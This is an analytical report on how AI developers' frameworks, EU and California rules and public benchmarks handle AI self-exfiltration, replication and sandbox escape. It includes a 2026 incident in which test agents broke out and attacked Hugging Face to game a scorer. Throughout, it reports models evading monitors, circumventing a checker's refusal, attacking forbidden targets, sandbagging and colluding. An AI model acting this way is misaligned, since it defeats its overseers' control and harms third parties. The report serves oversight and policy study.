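Meta rates a model that can do none of these "moderate or lower" and requires no specific safeguards for it. Otherwise, Meta runs harder tests. In one, the model must identify the systems that monitor it and either disable them or avoid detection. Meta counts a model as able to do this if it succeeds "with high consistency" or if Meta cannot rule out the ability with reasonable confidence. As with Google DeepMind's stealth level, this puts the burden of proof on the company.

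These tests would catch some escapes better than others. An agent would show much of what Meta is looking for if it disabled the monitoring on its sandbox and left unnoticed, but very little if it left through a gap nobody was watching. The monitoring threshold doesn't apply to a stolen model that replicates on rented servers, because there are no Meta monitors for it to evade.

Omitting replication is a particular problem for Meta because it sometimes publishes a model's weights. Anyone can download such a model, and Meta can't monitor the copies, so whether a copy could keep itself running and spread matters far more than whether the model could exfiltrate itself. Meta promises more thorough elicitation before an open release, including training the model in particular domains to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. Meta has no test of replication, but the same approach would suit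 one.

### Meta's example scores and the end of "Stop"

Meta also tests propensity, for which it gives numerical thresholds. A model that has reached certain checkpoint abilities should score at least 40% on MASK and at most 50% on the Agent Misalignment test. MASK measures honesty by comparing a model's answers to neutral questions with what it says under pressure to lie. If Meta's score is the share of cases in which the model doesn't lie, a model could pass while lying more than half the time. Meta calls the figures illustrative and treats them as one input into a broader judgement, so missing them wouldn't necessarily prevent a release.

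Meta's Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model a risk level. A model is high risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to one of Meta's catastrophic scenarios. It is critical risk if continuing to develop it could do so, or if it would be essential to such a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned deployment.

In April 2026, Meta changed its response to a critical model from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta must still reduce the risk before it proceeds, so the change may matter less than the wording suggests. The revision also made the higher levels easier to reach by no longer requiring that a model "uniquely enable" a scenario. However, Meta promises to protect a critical model's weights against tampering and exfiltration only as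 far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The row for high-risk models doesn't include this qualification, though their weights should need less protection.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a panel grades AI companies, counts Meta's loss-of-control provisions among the industry's constructive attempts, but its panellists judged these attempts "entirely inadequate". They also objected to relying on methods such as chain-of-thought monitoring because "detection is not prevention". This objection applies particularly to escape, since an alarm raised after the weights have left comes too late to prevent it.

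### How xAI's numerical limit failed

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, used to have the simplest numerical rule of the developers compared here. In the previous version of its policy, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), it would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate on MASK was below one in two. The company reasoned that a tendency to deceive might make a loss of control more likely.

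The rule was easy to check, but it measured deception, which doesn't show whether a model can escape or copy itself to another server. A limit of half is also very lenient for a company worried about deception.

Even so, one of xAI's models failed to meet it. According to the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1 a week after publishing an earlier version of the framework with the same 50% limit. The model's dishonesty rate was 71.9%. The post says xAI didn't directly acknowledge breaking its own rule. xAI argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous areas, and that the MASK result wasn't a serious concern because people would use the model for coding, not as a general assistant.

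The first argument is reasonable, since a weaker model can do less harm. The second is odd because, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out, coding agents also pose a risk of loss of control. They run code and use tools, which is how a model would get out of a sandbox. The episode shows that a company can publish a number and still excuse itself after breaking the rule. But if xAI hadn't published a number, outsiders couldn't have seen that it had broken the rule.

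The June 2026 version has no numerical limit for loss of control. xAI says it uses "a set of benchmarks" and reviews "risk tiers" for each risk, but it doesn't name the benchmarks or describe the tiers. It decides by "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence" and doesn't say who makes this judgment. Under this version, nobody outside the company could tell whether a dishonesty rate of 71.9% broke a rule.

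xAI calls scenarios in which an AI system escapes its developers "speculative", and notes that many of them assume hacking skills. It mentions replication in brackets, as an example of what a model might use those skills for: "to surreptitiously replicate across servers or prevent shutdown". Since xAI already tracks those skills as a misuse risk, it seems to regard the danger as partly covered.

xAI's tests for hacking skill may well apply to these risks too, but its safeguards mostly don't. For cyberattacks, xAI focuses on what models could do "in concert with human actors", and it trains them to refuse requests from people who want to attack something. That training doesn't help if a model attacks something without being asked. xAI's promise to test agents in controlled sandboxes is more relevant, though it doesn't say what result would worry it. It also says that it "may" temporarily shut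 down a system if leaving it running would unjustifiably increase a risk, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

### Microsoft's missing levels and Amazon's silence

Microsoft made loss of control one of its "tracked high-risk capabilities" in February 2026. A model has this capability if it can undermine human control to the point that it can no longer be reliably directed, modified or shut down "when deployed". Read literally, this definition leaves out a model that escapes during training or testing. Microsoft rates most tracked capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, but it has no such levels for loss of control. It is still researching how to evaluate the risk and how much of it to accept.

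The closest thing to a replication threshold is a separate capability called "advanced autonomy":

- **Low.** The model completes a few basic tasks, such as software tasks that take a person less than an hour.
- **Medium.** It does a few hours' worth of software work, but needs people to step in when something complicated goes wrong.
- **High.** It does a range of general tasks that would take a person several days and recovers from complex errors, or it does the vast majority of coding tasks at an expert's level.
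- **Critical.** It fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the labour cost and greatly speeds it up.

Recovering from errors would help a model keep itself running without human help, so the high level overlaps with ARA more than a test of coding alone would. But these levels describe useful work, and a model can reach them without earning money, renting servers or staying online while people try to shut it down.

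Microsoft's framework requires it to reduce a model's risk rating from high or critical to low or medium before deployment. If it can't, it "will pause development and deployment". Its executive officers or their delegates make the deployment decision. For models at the critical level, the company expects to limit the physical bandwidth between the machines that hold the weights and the outside world. This is one of the few measures in any framework that would hinder a thief and an escaping model about equally, because weights are very large files. But loss of control has no critical level, so a model would have to be rated critical in another category before its rating led Microsoft to apply this limit.

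Amazon has thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks and for automated AI research, but none for replication or escape. A model reaches the research threshold if it can replace human researchers and fully automate the "research, development, and deployment" of dangerous frontier models. Such a model could deploy other models unaided, so it could very probably replicate by deploying itself. But a model might be able to replicate long before it reached this threshold, and Amazon's framework would not require anything at that point.

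Amazon's commitment also begins only at public deployment. Amazon won't publicly deploy a model that reaches a threshold until appropriate safeguards are in place, but it doesn't promise to stop training the model or using it internally. The evaluation team reports the result to the senior vice-president whose team developed the model, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel, and senior leadership then approves the safeguards. Amazon describes its security measures as protection against people who want to steal the weights or remove the guardrails, and doesn't discuss a model that might exfiltrate its own weights.

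### Red and yellow lines in the Chinese framework

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* lists self-replication as one of seven risk areas. The others include cyberattacks, strategic deception and uncontrolled autonomous AI research, which American frameworks often use as substitutes for replication. Under this framework, a model can reach the self-replication threshold without being skilled at deception or research, as was originally true of ARA thresholds.

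The researchers assess each risk by considering where the model operates, where the threat comes from and which abilities make the harm possible. They then compare the result with a yellow line, which is an early warning, and a red line, which is a threshold they consider intolerable. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds have a similar purpose, but the company no longer has a critical level for replication, so it has no alert threshold for that risk.

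*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reads more like a risk assessment of the whole field than one company's release policy. Other developers may learn something about their models from its red lines, but the framework can't oblige them to stop if a model crosses one.

### Loss of control in the EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), written by independent experts, has a chapter on safety and security. The code is voluntary, but *EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that it is meant to help developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

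xAI took its four main risk areas from this chapter, and they include loss of control. It uses the chapter's terminology, under which loss of control means "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A developer that signs the code must also give the EU's AI Office a report on how it has identified, analysed and reduced such risks before it puts a model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, another law firm's summary.

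This definition is broader than Meta's in one way, because people don't have to lose control permanently. It still covers some of the cases in this area much better than others:

- If a model copies its weights to an outside server and runs there, its developer can no longer shut that copy down, so the definition fits well.
- If an agent leaves its sandbox while the weights stay on the developer's machines, the developer can usually switch it off. The definition might still fit if nobody notices, since people can't reliably direct something they don't know is happening.
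- If a thief runs a stolen model that obeys, the developer has lost control but the thief hasn't. The word "humans" could refer to either of them. The definition fits clearly only once the model stops obeying the thief as well.

The Code also mentions self-exfiltration in its security requirements. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists four requirements for dealing with insider threats. Developers must screen staff who could read or alter unreleased weights, train people to recognise insider threats, check training data for tampering, and sandbox models to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration. Grouping sandboxes with background checks in effect treats the model as a possible insider, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework groups them the same way. The sandbox requirement applies whether or not a model has been shown to be able to escape, so it avoids the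 problem of testing for that ability.

### Reporting deadlines in Europe

Developers that sign the Code must report serious incidents to the AI Office. According to BCLP, the deadline is two days if a model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The five-day deadline is most likely to apply to self-exfiltration. If a developer's weights end up on someone else's server, it would be hard to deny that its cybersecurity had failed, whether a person or the model moved them. It is less clear whether the deadline applies to a sandbox escape. If the agent broke into another company's systems, that company has suffered a breach, and the developer would struggle to call it minor. The developer could reasonably doubt that an escape was serious if the agent only reached the open internet and read some web pages.

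Latham & Watkins notes that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, which gives developers some leeway. The reporting deadlines are therefore more precise than the criteria for what triggers them, and no deadline applies if a company decides that an escape wasn't serious.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, refers directly to a model that evades control. xAI reproduced its definition of catastrophic risk in the December 2025 framework. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model must contribute materially to the harm. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must also arise from a single incident in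 which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

A model that evades control, for example by copying itself to a hundred servers, poses a catastrophic risk in the legal sense only if this could plausibly lead to mass casualties or enormous losses. This definition is much narrower than the ARA thresholds of 2023, under which the ability alone was reason to act.

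The words "development" and "storage" are usefully broad because they cover models that the company has never released, even those it only keeps on a disk. Amazon's commitment about public deployment doesn't cover these models.

The phrase "single incident" is harder to apply to replication. If many copies each commit a modest fraud, the total might pass $1 billion without any one fraud coming close. One could argue that the original escape was the incident and all the later harm arose from it. That seems a fair reading, but a company's lawyers could dispute it.

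Replication might also count without any evasion. A stolen model that pays for its servers through fraud, with nobody supervising it, falls under the second item, because the definition of theft includes "theft by false pretense". California's definition, unlike OpenAI's definition of ARA, doesn't exclude hacking or other skills that the developer tracks elsewhere.

The public may not learn much about how developers assess these risks in the models they use internally. While the bill was before the legislature, a California State Assembly committee analysis recorded that it no longer required developers to publish these assessments. Developers would instead send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which would keep them confidential. Confidentiality makes sense for security, because a detailed account of how a model might escape could help someone steal it. But a model may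 first escape during internal use, so outsiders will have the least information about the stage they would most like to check.

### Abilities foreseen and events that happened

Framework thresholds are based on what a model could do, whereas reporting duties apply to something that has already happened and can apply even if nobody foresaw it.

If a model far below any threshold gets through a gap in its sandbox and damages another company's systems, the developer may still have to report a serious incident. A self-exfiltration threshold would require safeguards for a model skilled enough to take its own weights, even if it never tries and there is no incident to report.

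A company can spend weeks deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can ask for more tests if the first results are unclear. When it has five days to report an incident, it has to decide quickly, and the regulator that receives the report can ask questions. However, a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Anthropic's main worry is unnoticed sabotage, and only testing or monitoring in advance is likely to help with that.

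Some companies reconsider a model's risks after incidents. xAI lists a serious incident among the events that may lead to new evaluations, and Meta says it would update its published report on a model involved in a major incident. Neither says an escape would move the model to a higher risk level.

### Legal terms in company documents

The law has begun to shape the frameworks. In its change log, Microsoft describes the February 2026 version of its framework as an update following the EU Code, California's act and New York's RAISE Act, another state law on frontier AI. The changes include adding loss of control as a tracked capability and matching the framework's scope to that of the regulations. Microsoft's definition of loss of control ends with almost the same words that xAI credits to the Code.

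This improves on the 2025 version, which didn't track loss of control at all. It also gives companies a shared vocabulary, which makes their reports easier to compare. But Microsoft could copy the definition much faster than it could develop a test for it. No test result can yet give a model any rating for loss of control, although a model that can do several days of ordinary work unaided can be rated high risk for autonomy. The Future of Life Institute found the same weakness across the industry, where companies are publishing and updating frameworks with "weak teeth" as legal deadlines approach.

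## Which tests measure these abilities, and what have they found?

Public tests cover most of the steps a model would need to leave its developer and survive on its own, but mostly one at a time and in simplified settings. In these tests, models from 2026 have broken some kinds of software that sandboxes rely on, taken over a simulated company network, and copied working models onto poorly protected servers. No public test measures whether a model could get its own weights past its developer's real security, or keep its copies running for long while people tried to shut them down.

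### Getting out of the sandbox

The most direct test of this step is Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI evaluation in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Its 22 targets run code, read files or filter outgoing traffic, and are inspired by software in OpenAI's own systems. The model receives the source code and an isolated copy of each target, and succeeds if it recovers a secret string that the target was supposed to protect.

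GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 10 of the 22 targets, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on one. All but one of the flaws were previously unknown, so Astra is unlikely to have learned them in training. It broke four of the five targets that run code, five of the fourteen file readers and one of the three traffic filters. The filters may matter most for an escape, because an agent that controls its own machine still needs a way to reach the outside world. But three filters are too few to tell how well Astra can get past them.

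Sandbox Bench measures only the first layer of OpenAI's sandbox, so the score doesn't mean that Astra has an almost even chance of getting out. OpenAI calls the software in this layer "not load bearing" for its security, because containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines surround it. The benchmark helps the company decide which parts of the layer to strengthen.

OpenAI also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, to see whether it could break well-protected software unaided. Experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them to run code outside the browser's sandbox. The copy it first attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, but Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also gained extra privileges on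 the operating system within 12 hours. These demonstrations don't give a success rate, but they are better evidence than Sandbox Bench that Astra can get through several defences in a row. They contributed to OpenAI's decision to rate Astra Critical for cybersecurity.

Irregular, an outside laboratory, found clearer limits to Astra's abilities. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for Sol, but it broke no fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's browser result unless Irregular and OpenAI defined "hardened" differently. A well-built, correctly configured sandbox might still contain Astra.

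### Reaching the weights

An agent that leaves its sandbox still has to find the machine that holds the weights and take control of it. The closest public tests of this ability are cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack over many steps.

OpenAI's cyber range has 15 scenarios. A model gets 16 attempts at each and passes if at least one works. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 passed 11 scenarios, or 73%, while the slightly earlier GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12. This scoring makes sense if a model can retry unnoticed, but it overstates the danger if the developer would catch the first clumsy attempt, and two of the four scenarios GPT-5.4 failed involved evading detection or getting past a firewall. The range was one of three tests that led OpenAI to treat GPT-5.4 as High for cybersecurity, because OpenAI couldn't rule out that level of ability.

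In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results from a harder range called Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), it simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research, and AISI didn't plant a way in. The model starts without login details and must gain administrator control of the research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did this in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. Sol never did. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

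An AI company might well keep its weights in a similar research area, so Zero Energy probably comes closest to publicly testing whether a model could reach them. A setup error let the models contact internal systems that AISI had meant to be unreachable at the start. The result is therefore weaker evidence that models can attack from outside, though a model at its own developer may also start with some inside access. A bigger limitation is that the models only had to take control of the research systems, and didn't have to copy anything out, let alone files as large as a model's weights. Doing all this unnoticed is a further ability, which Google DeepMind's tests of stealth and situational awareness try to measure.

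### Money, computing power and staying online

AISI's RepliBench, from 2025, is the best-known public test of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). Its tasks fall into four families: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy on it, and keeping access to it. In one task, a model must pass the identity checks that financial services require, and in another it must buy computing power from a cloud provider.

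RepliBench has 20 evaluations, and AISI tracks 11 of them over time. Each model normally gets ten attempts at a task, and its score is its average success rate. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 scored below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models, which AISI doesn't name, had scored above 60%. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to install copies of themselves and keep access, both of which a model would need to do to persist after renting a server.

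An average of 60% doesn't mean that a model would replicate in 60% of attempts. If a model had to complete four steps in a row, with an independent 60% chance at each, it would succeed about 13% of the time. A real model might do better by retrying failed steps, or worse because somebody caught it. AISI noted that a model would have to complete the steps in sequence while remaining undetected, and judged that the models it had tested were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Elsewhere, it describes replication skills as improving "only in controlled, simplified environments".

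RepliBench measures what models can do when testers give them the task. AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025, and AISI had no evidence at that point of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind no longer have replication thresholds, so no RepliBench score would trigger one. OpenAI's capability assessments for GPT-5.4 and Astra cover its three Tracked Categories and include no replication test.

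### Copying a model from server to server

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) tested several of these steps together. An agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy over everything needed to run a model, and start the model there. The new copy then had to do the same to another server. Success rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4 to 81% with Claude Opus 4.6, and from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. In one demonstration, the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B started from a single prompt and spread across four machines on three continents without human help, using a different flaw to enter each one.

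The study concludes that autonomous self-replication is "no longer hypothetical", which is fair if replication means producing working copies that can produce more copies. Its results, compared with those from RepliBench in 2025, also suggest that installing a copy has become less of an obstacle, though the two tests are too different to compare their scores directly. But taking over poorly defended servers doesn't show that a model can break into well-defended ones or earn money, or that its copies would survive once the servers' owners noticed them.

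Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the weights of these models, so an agent running on Opus 4.6 presumably copied a different model's weights. The experiment therefore measures hacking and installation but not self-exfiltration. That makes it more relevant to a stolen model, the case the original ARA thresholds were written for.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether models can replicate. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, compared two from 2025. Pan and colleagues reported successful replication in a few connected scenarios, which the review rated as weak evidence that models can replicate. Black and colleagues tested a wider range of separate tasks and found that models fell short, which the review rated as weak evidence against. Neither study had a model obtain resources, avoid detection and keep expanding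 without human help. The results may therefore differ mostly because the studies tested different parts of replication.

Grading how far a model gets can make such results easier to compare. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, defines levels of replication and persistence and scores models against them in a standard setting. A developer could put a level like this in a framework more easily than an average success rate, because a level describes what the model did.

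### What models do without being asked

The tests described so far measure ability, but others measure propensity by giving a model an opportunity to break a rule and seeing whether it does.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put GPT-5.4 in scenarios where it could have worked against its developers. OpenAI reports that Apollo saw no attempts to self-exfiltrate or disable oversight, and found an overall deception rate of about 1% when nothing in the prompt encouraged deception. This is more reassuring than the o1 result from 2024, but it applies only to the scenarios Apollo tried.

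OpenAI's Astra card includes several tests of whether a model respects restrictions. One uses Codex, the company's coding agent, in which a second model checks certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. The test begins just after this checker refuses a command. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by trying something similar again. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in the checker's setup. Astra never tried to get around the refusal. In another test, the obstacle was an access error or a content rule at work, and Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra.

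After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test that resembled it more closely. The test gave models very hard hacking problems and included an easier target in the surrounding infrastructure, which they had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of runs. Astra did so in none, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3%. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on similar traps, though it did penalise cheating on other tasks during training. It also warns that the test covers only two planted services, so a rate of zero doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary.

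AISI placed Astra in a simulated cybersecurity evaluation where earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models generated the responses, so Astra couldn't reach a real system. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access. Some of these were supply chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people use. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

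AISI published its own account on 28 September 2026, with different numbers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rate of completed supply chain attacks as 29.2% for Astra, 6.3% for Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. The later figure is higher despite a stricter definition of success, which counts only completed attacks. AISI may have changed the scenarios or used a different set of runs.

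Astra behaved worse than Sol in AISI's test but much better than Sol in OpenAI's. This may be because AISI's comparison counts only completed attacks, so a model that tried and failed would look better behaved than it was. The scenarios may also have prompted misbehavior in different ways. A propensity score is therefore hard to apply outside the scenario that produced it, and a developer that relies on one should test a wide range of situations.

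Astra's requests for permission are also hard to interpret. It often asked before attacking, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is a good sign, but it doesn't make a model much easier to control if the model treats any reply as approval.

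Tests of sabotage have produced less worrying results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed cases, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research. AISI later found no sabotage by Astra in similar tests. These results are relevant to Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems, which is mostly about models that cause harm from inside the company.

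### Tasks that stand in for real security

Every score above depends on how closely the test's defences resemble those a model would really face. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. AISI also had to turn off a Windows security feature for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent updates. According to Help Net Security, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result didn't show a model could evade a capable security team. OpenAI's range has no active defenders either, and it has fewer distractions than a network people have used for years.

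A test can also be harder than reality. Zero Energy had no real users and none of the old, neglected systems found in most organisations, both of which often help attackers. Its one realistic mistake was the setup error in its router, which the models exploited. Tests usually measure whether a model can beat a defence that works as intended, but for a sandbox escape, differences between the intended defence and the installed one may matter more.

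Another problem is that a model may remember the answers. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to exploit known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspects that memory inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded with a different one it recalled. An attacker could also benefit from such recall, but a score that depends on it is weaker evidence of how the model would do against a sandbox it had never seen. OpenAI partly addressed this by building a second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than Sol on that version.

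### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly write in their reasoning that they may be being tested. Apollo saw this in 21.3% of its GPT-5.4 samples. For Astra, the rate was 41.1% at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. These figures count only awareness that models put into words, so the real rates may be higher. Given this awareness and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

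The main worry in a test of ability is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms and its score comes out too low. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no model reasoning about doing this, although a few models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The search covered models up to 2025 and relied on what they wrote down. OpenAI has since found that Astra can sandbag undetected when testers instruct it to. A low score from a model like Astra is therefore less reassuring than it would once have been, though the finding doesn't mean that Astra has hidden its abilities.

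A propensity test can understate danger if the model behaves well because it thinks someone is watching, or overstate it if the model behaves badly because it thinks nothing is real. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that the targets were fake, the test would be much weaker evidence of danger.

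However, that defence works only if the model can reliably tell real systems from simulated ones, because a model that mistakes a real system for a fake one could attack it and do real damage. According to OpenAI's card, models from other developers have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits. When agents took real actions during one of AISI's own evaluations, AISI couldn't be certain when they understood that the actions were real, or how far they believed they were in a fictional test.

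One partial solution is to test models on real work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, with Astra and Sol each taking the next turn and software simulating the tools' responses. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra mentioned a possible test in its reasoning in 9.6% of these tasks, far less often than in Apollo's scenarios. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so the models' voiced awareness of testing doesn't explain the improvement.

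These tasks have their own weakness, because ordinary coding work seldom gives a model much reason or opportunity to escape. The comparison also didn't entirely favour Astra, which the monitor flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials. Such searches could matter a great deal if Astra were trying to escape.

### Weak elicitation

OpenAI treats its capability scores as a lower bound. AISI says it may underestimate models because it often can't fine-tune them, doesn't use as much computing power as it could, and doesn't always build supporting software for the task.

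In one experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving the supporting software around a single model. The model's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and it needed only about 13% as much text to match the performance it had reached with ordinary software. An attacker with a few weeks could make similar improvements, and so could a model good enough at programming to work on its own tools.

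Time limits matter just as much. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy took more than 15 hours, and half of GPT-6 Astra's took more than 42. If AISI had stopped each run after eight hours, it would probably have recorded mostly failures and concluded that the network was safe from both models. If a framework's threshold depends on whether a model "can" do something, testing needs to allow at least as much time as an escaped or misbehaving model would have.

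Testers also have to decide whether to switch off a model's safeguards. AISI disabled them for Zero Energy, which makes sense in a test of ability because a thief could do the same. It also switched off the filters meant to block cyberattacks when it tested Astra for attacks outside the exercise. That result shows what the model tends to do, but not how often such an attack would get past OpenAI's normal protections.

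### Steps with no public test

The table compares each step towards independence with the nearest public test.

| Step | Nearest test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the sandbox | Sandbox Bench and OpenAI's browser and operating system tests | All of a developer's defences together, as engineers have actually set them up |
| Take the weights | Zero Energy and RepliBench's tasks on obtaining weights | The developer's real security, and moving very large files out unnoticed |
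| Get money and computing power | RepliBench | Doing so for long enough to cover costs while providers look for abuse |
| Install a copy | The server experiment from May 2026 | Well-protected servers, and the hardware a large frontier model needs |
| Persist | RepliBench and *SOCK* | Weeks or months of survival while people try to remove the copies |

The most important gap is in the second row. Only the developer can test a model against the real security around its weights, or allow someone else to. OpenAI's weights escape test and canary evaluations come close to this, but no developer appears to have published results from either kind of test. As a result, nobody outside these companies can say how close a current model is to being able to exfiltrate itself.

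Developers have good reason to keep the details secret, but they could publish the number of layers a model got through, the number of attempts and the time it had. Readers would learn a good deal from these figures without learning how the model did it.

Persistence is also difficult to test, because a realistic test would need to run for a long time while people tried to find and remove the copies, and releasing a model onto the internet to see whether it survived would be reckless. A closed network with a team of defenders would be safer, but it would leave out the real economy, where a model would have to earn money to keep running, and any people who might decide to help it.

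## Did the sandbox breakouts of 2026 cross any threshold?

After the best-documented breakout of 2026, OpenAI didn't announce that either model involved had reached a new threshold. In July, agents running on those models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Critics argued that at least one of the models had shown Critical ability in cybersecurity, which requires OpenAI to halt development under its Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI designated Astra, a model that took no part in the attack, as Critical based on its tests.

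### What happened in July

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release. Both ran in an environment meant to keep them off the internet, without the usual safeguards so that the scores would reflect their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got onto the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. The research model did most of this, but agents running on Sol reproduced one of its attacks and copied some private data.

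OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate, and that about 700 of those joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. The three investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, largely with AI agents.

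OpenAI first wrote that the models had been looking for secret information that would help them cheat on the test. Wijk and colleagues found instead that the agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers but believed that the automated scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how answers were obtained. On this account, the agents broke out to pass the test rather than to leave OpenAI for good.

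OpenAI missed and failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In May, agents in training began leaving each other messages and reached the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were misusing an internal service, but the staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity brought the service down. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and agents got out again the next day.

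Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. Its monitoring of models' reasoning hadn't covered these tests. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

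### What left OpenAI and what stayed

The attack was clearly a sandbox escape, but it is harder to say how close it came to self-exfiltration. OpenAI describes agents taking login credentials, code and private data. Its summary of the findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), neither reports nor expressly rules out that any model's weights left the company.

The most relevant event happened at OpenAI on 19 July, when agents gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters and reached credentials for its cloud services. The cluster supported the virtual machines in which models' code runs, so the agents may not have been close to reaching the machines that hold the weights. OpenAI doesn't explain in its summary how close they were. Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine this, because their investigation stopped at 13 July and excluded the break-in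 to OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI afterwards moved the research model's weights into restricted storage and began changing the keys that protect them, which was a sensible precaution whether or not anything had leaked.

OpenAI's current framework doesn't require the company to judge whether the model could have taken its own weights. The 2023 version, which had a self-exfiltration threshold, would have required this, and the break-in of 19 July would have been good evidence to start from.

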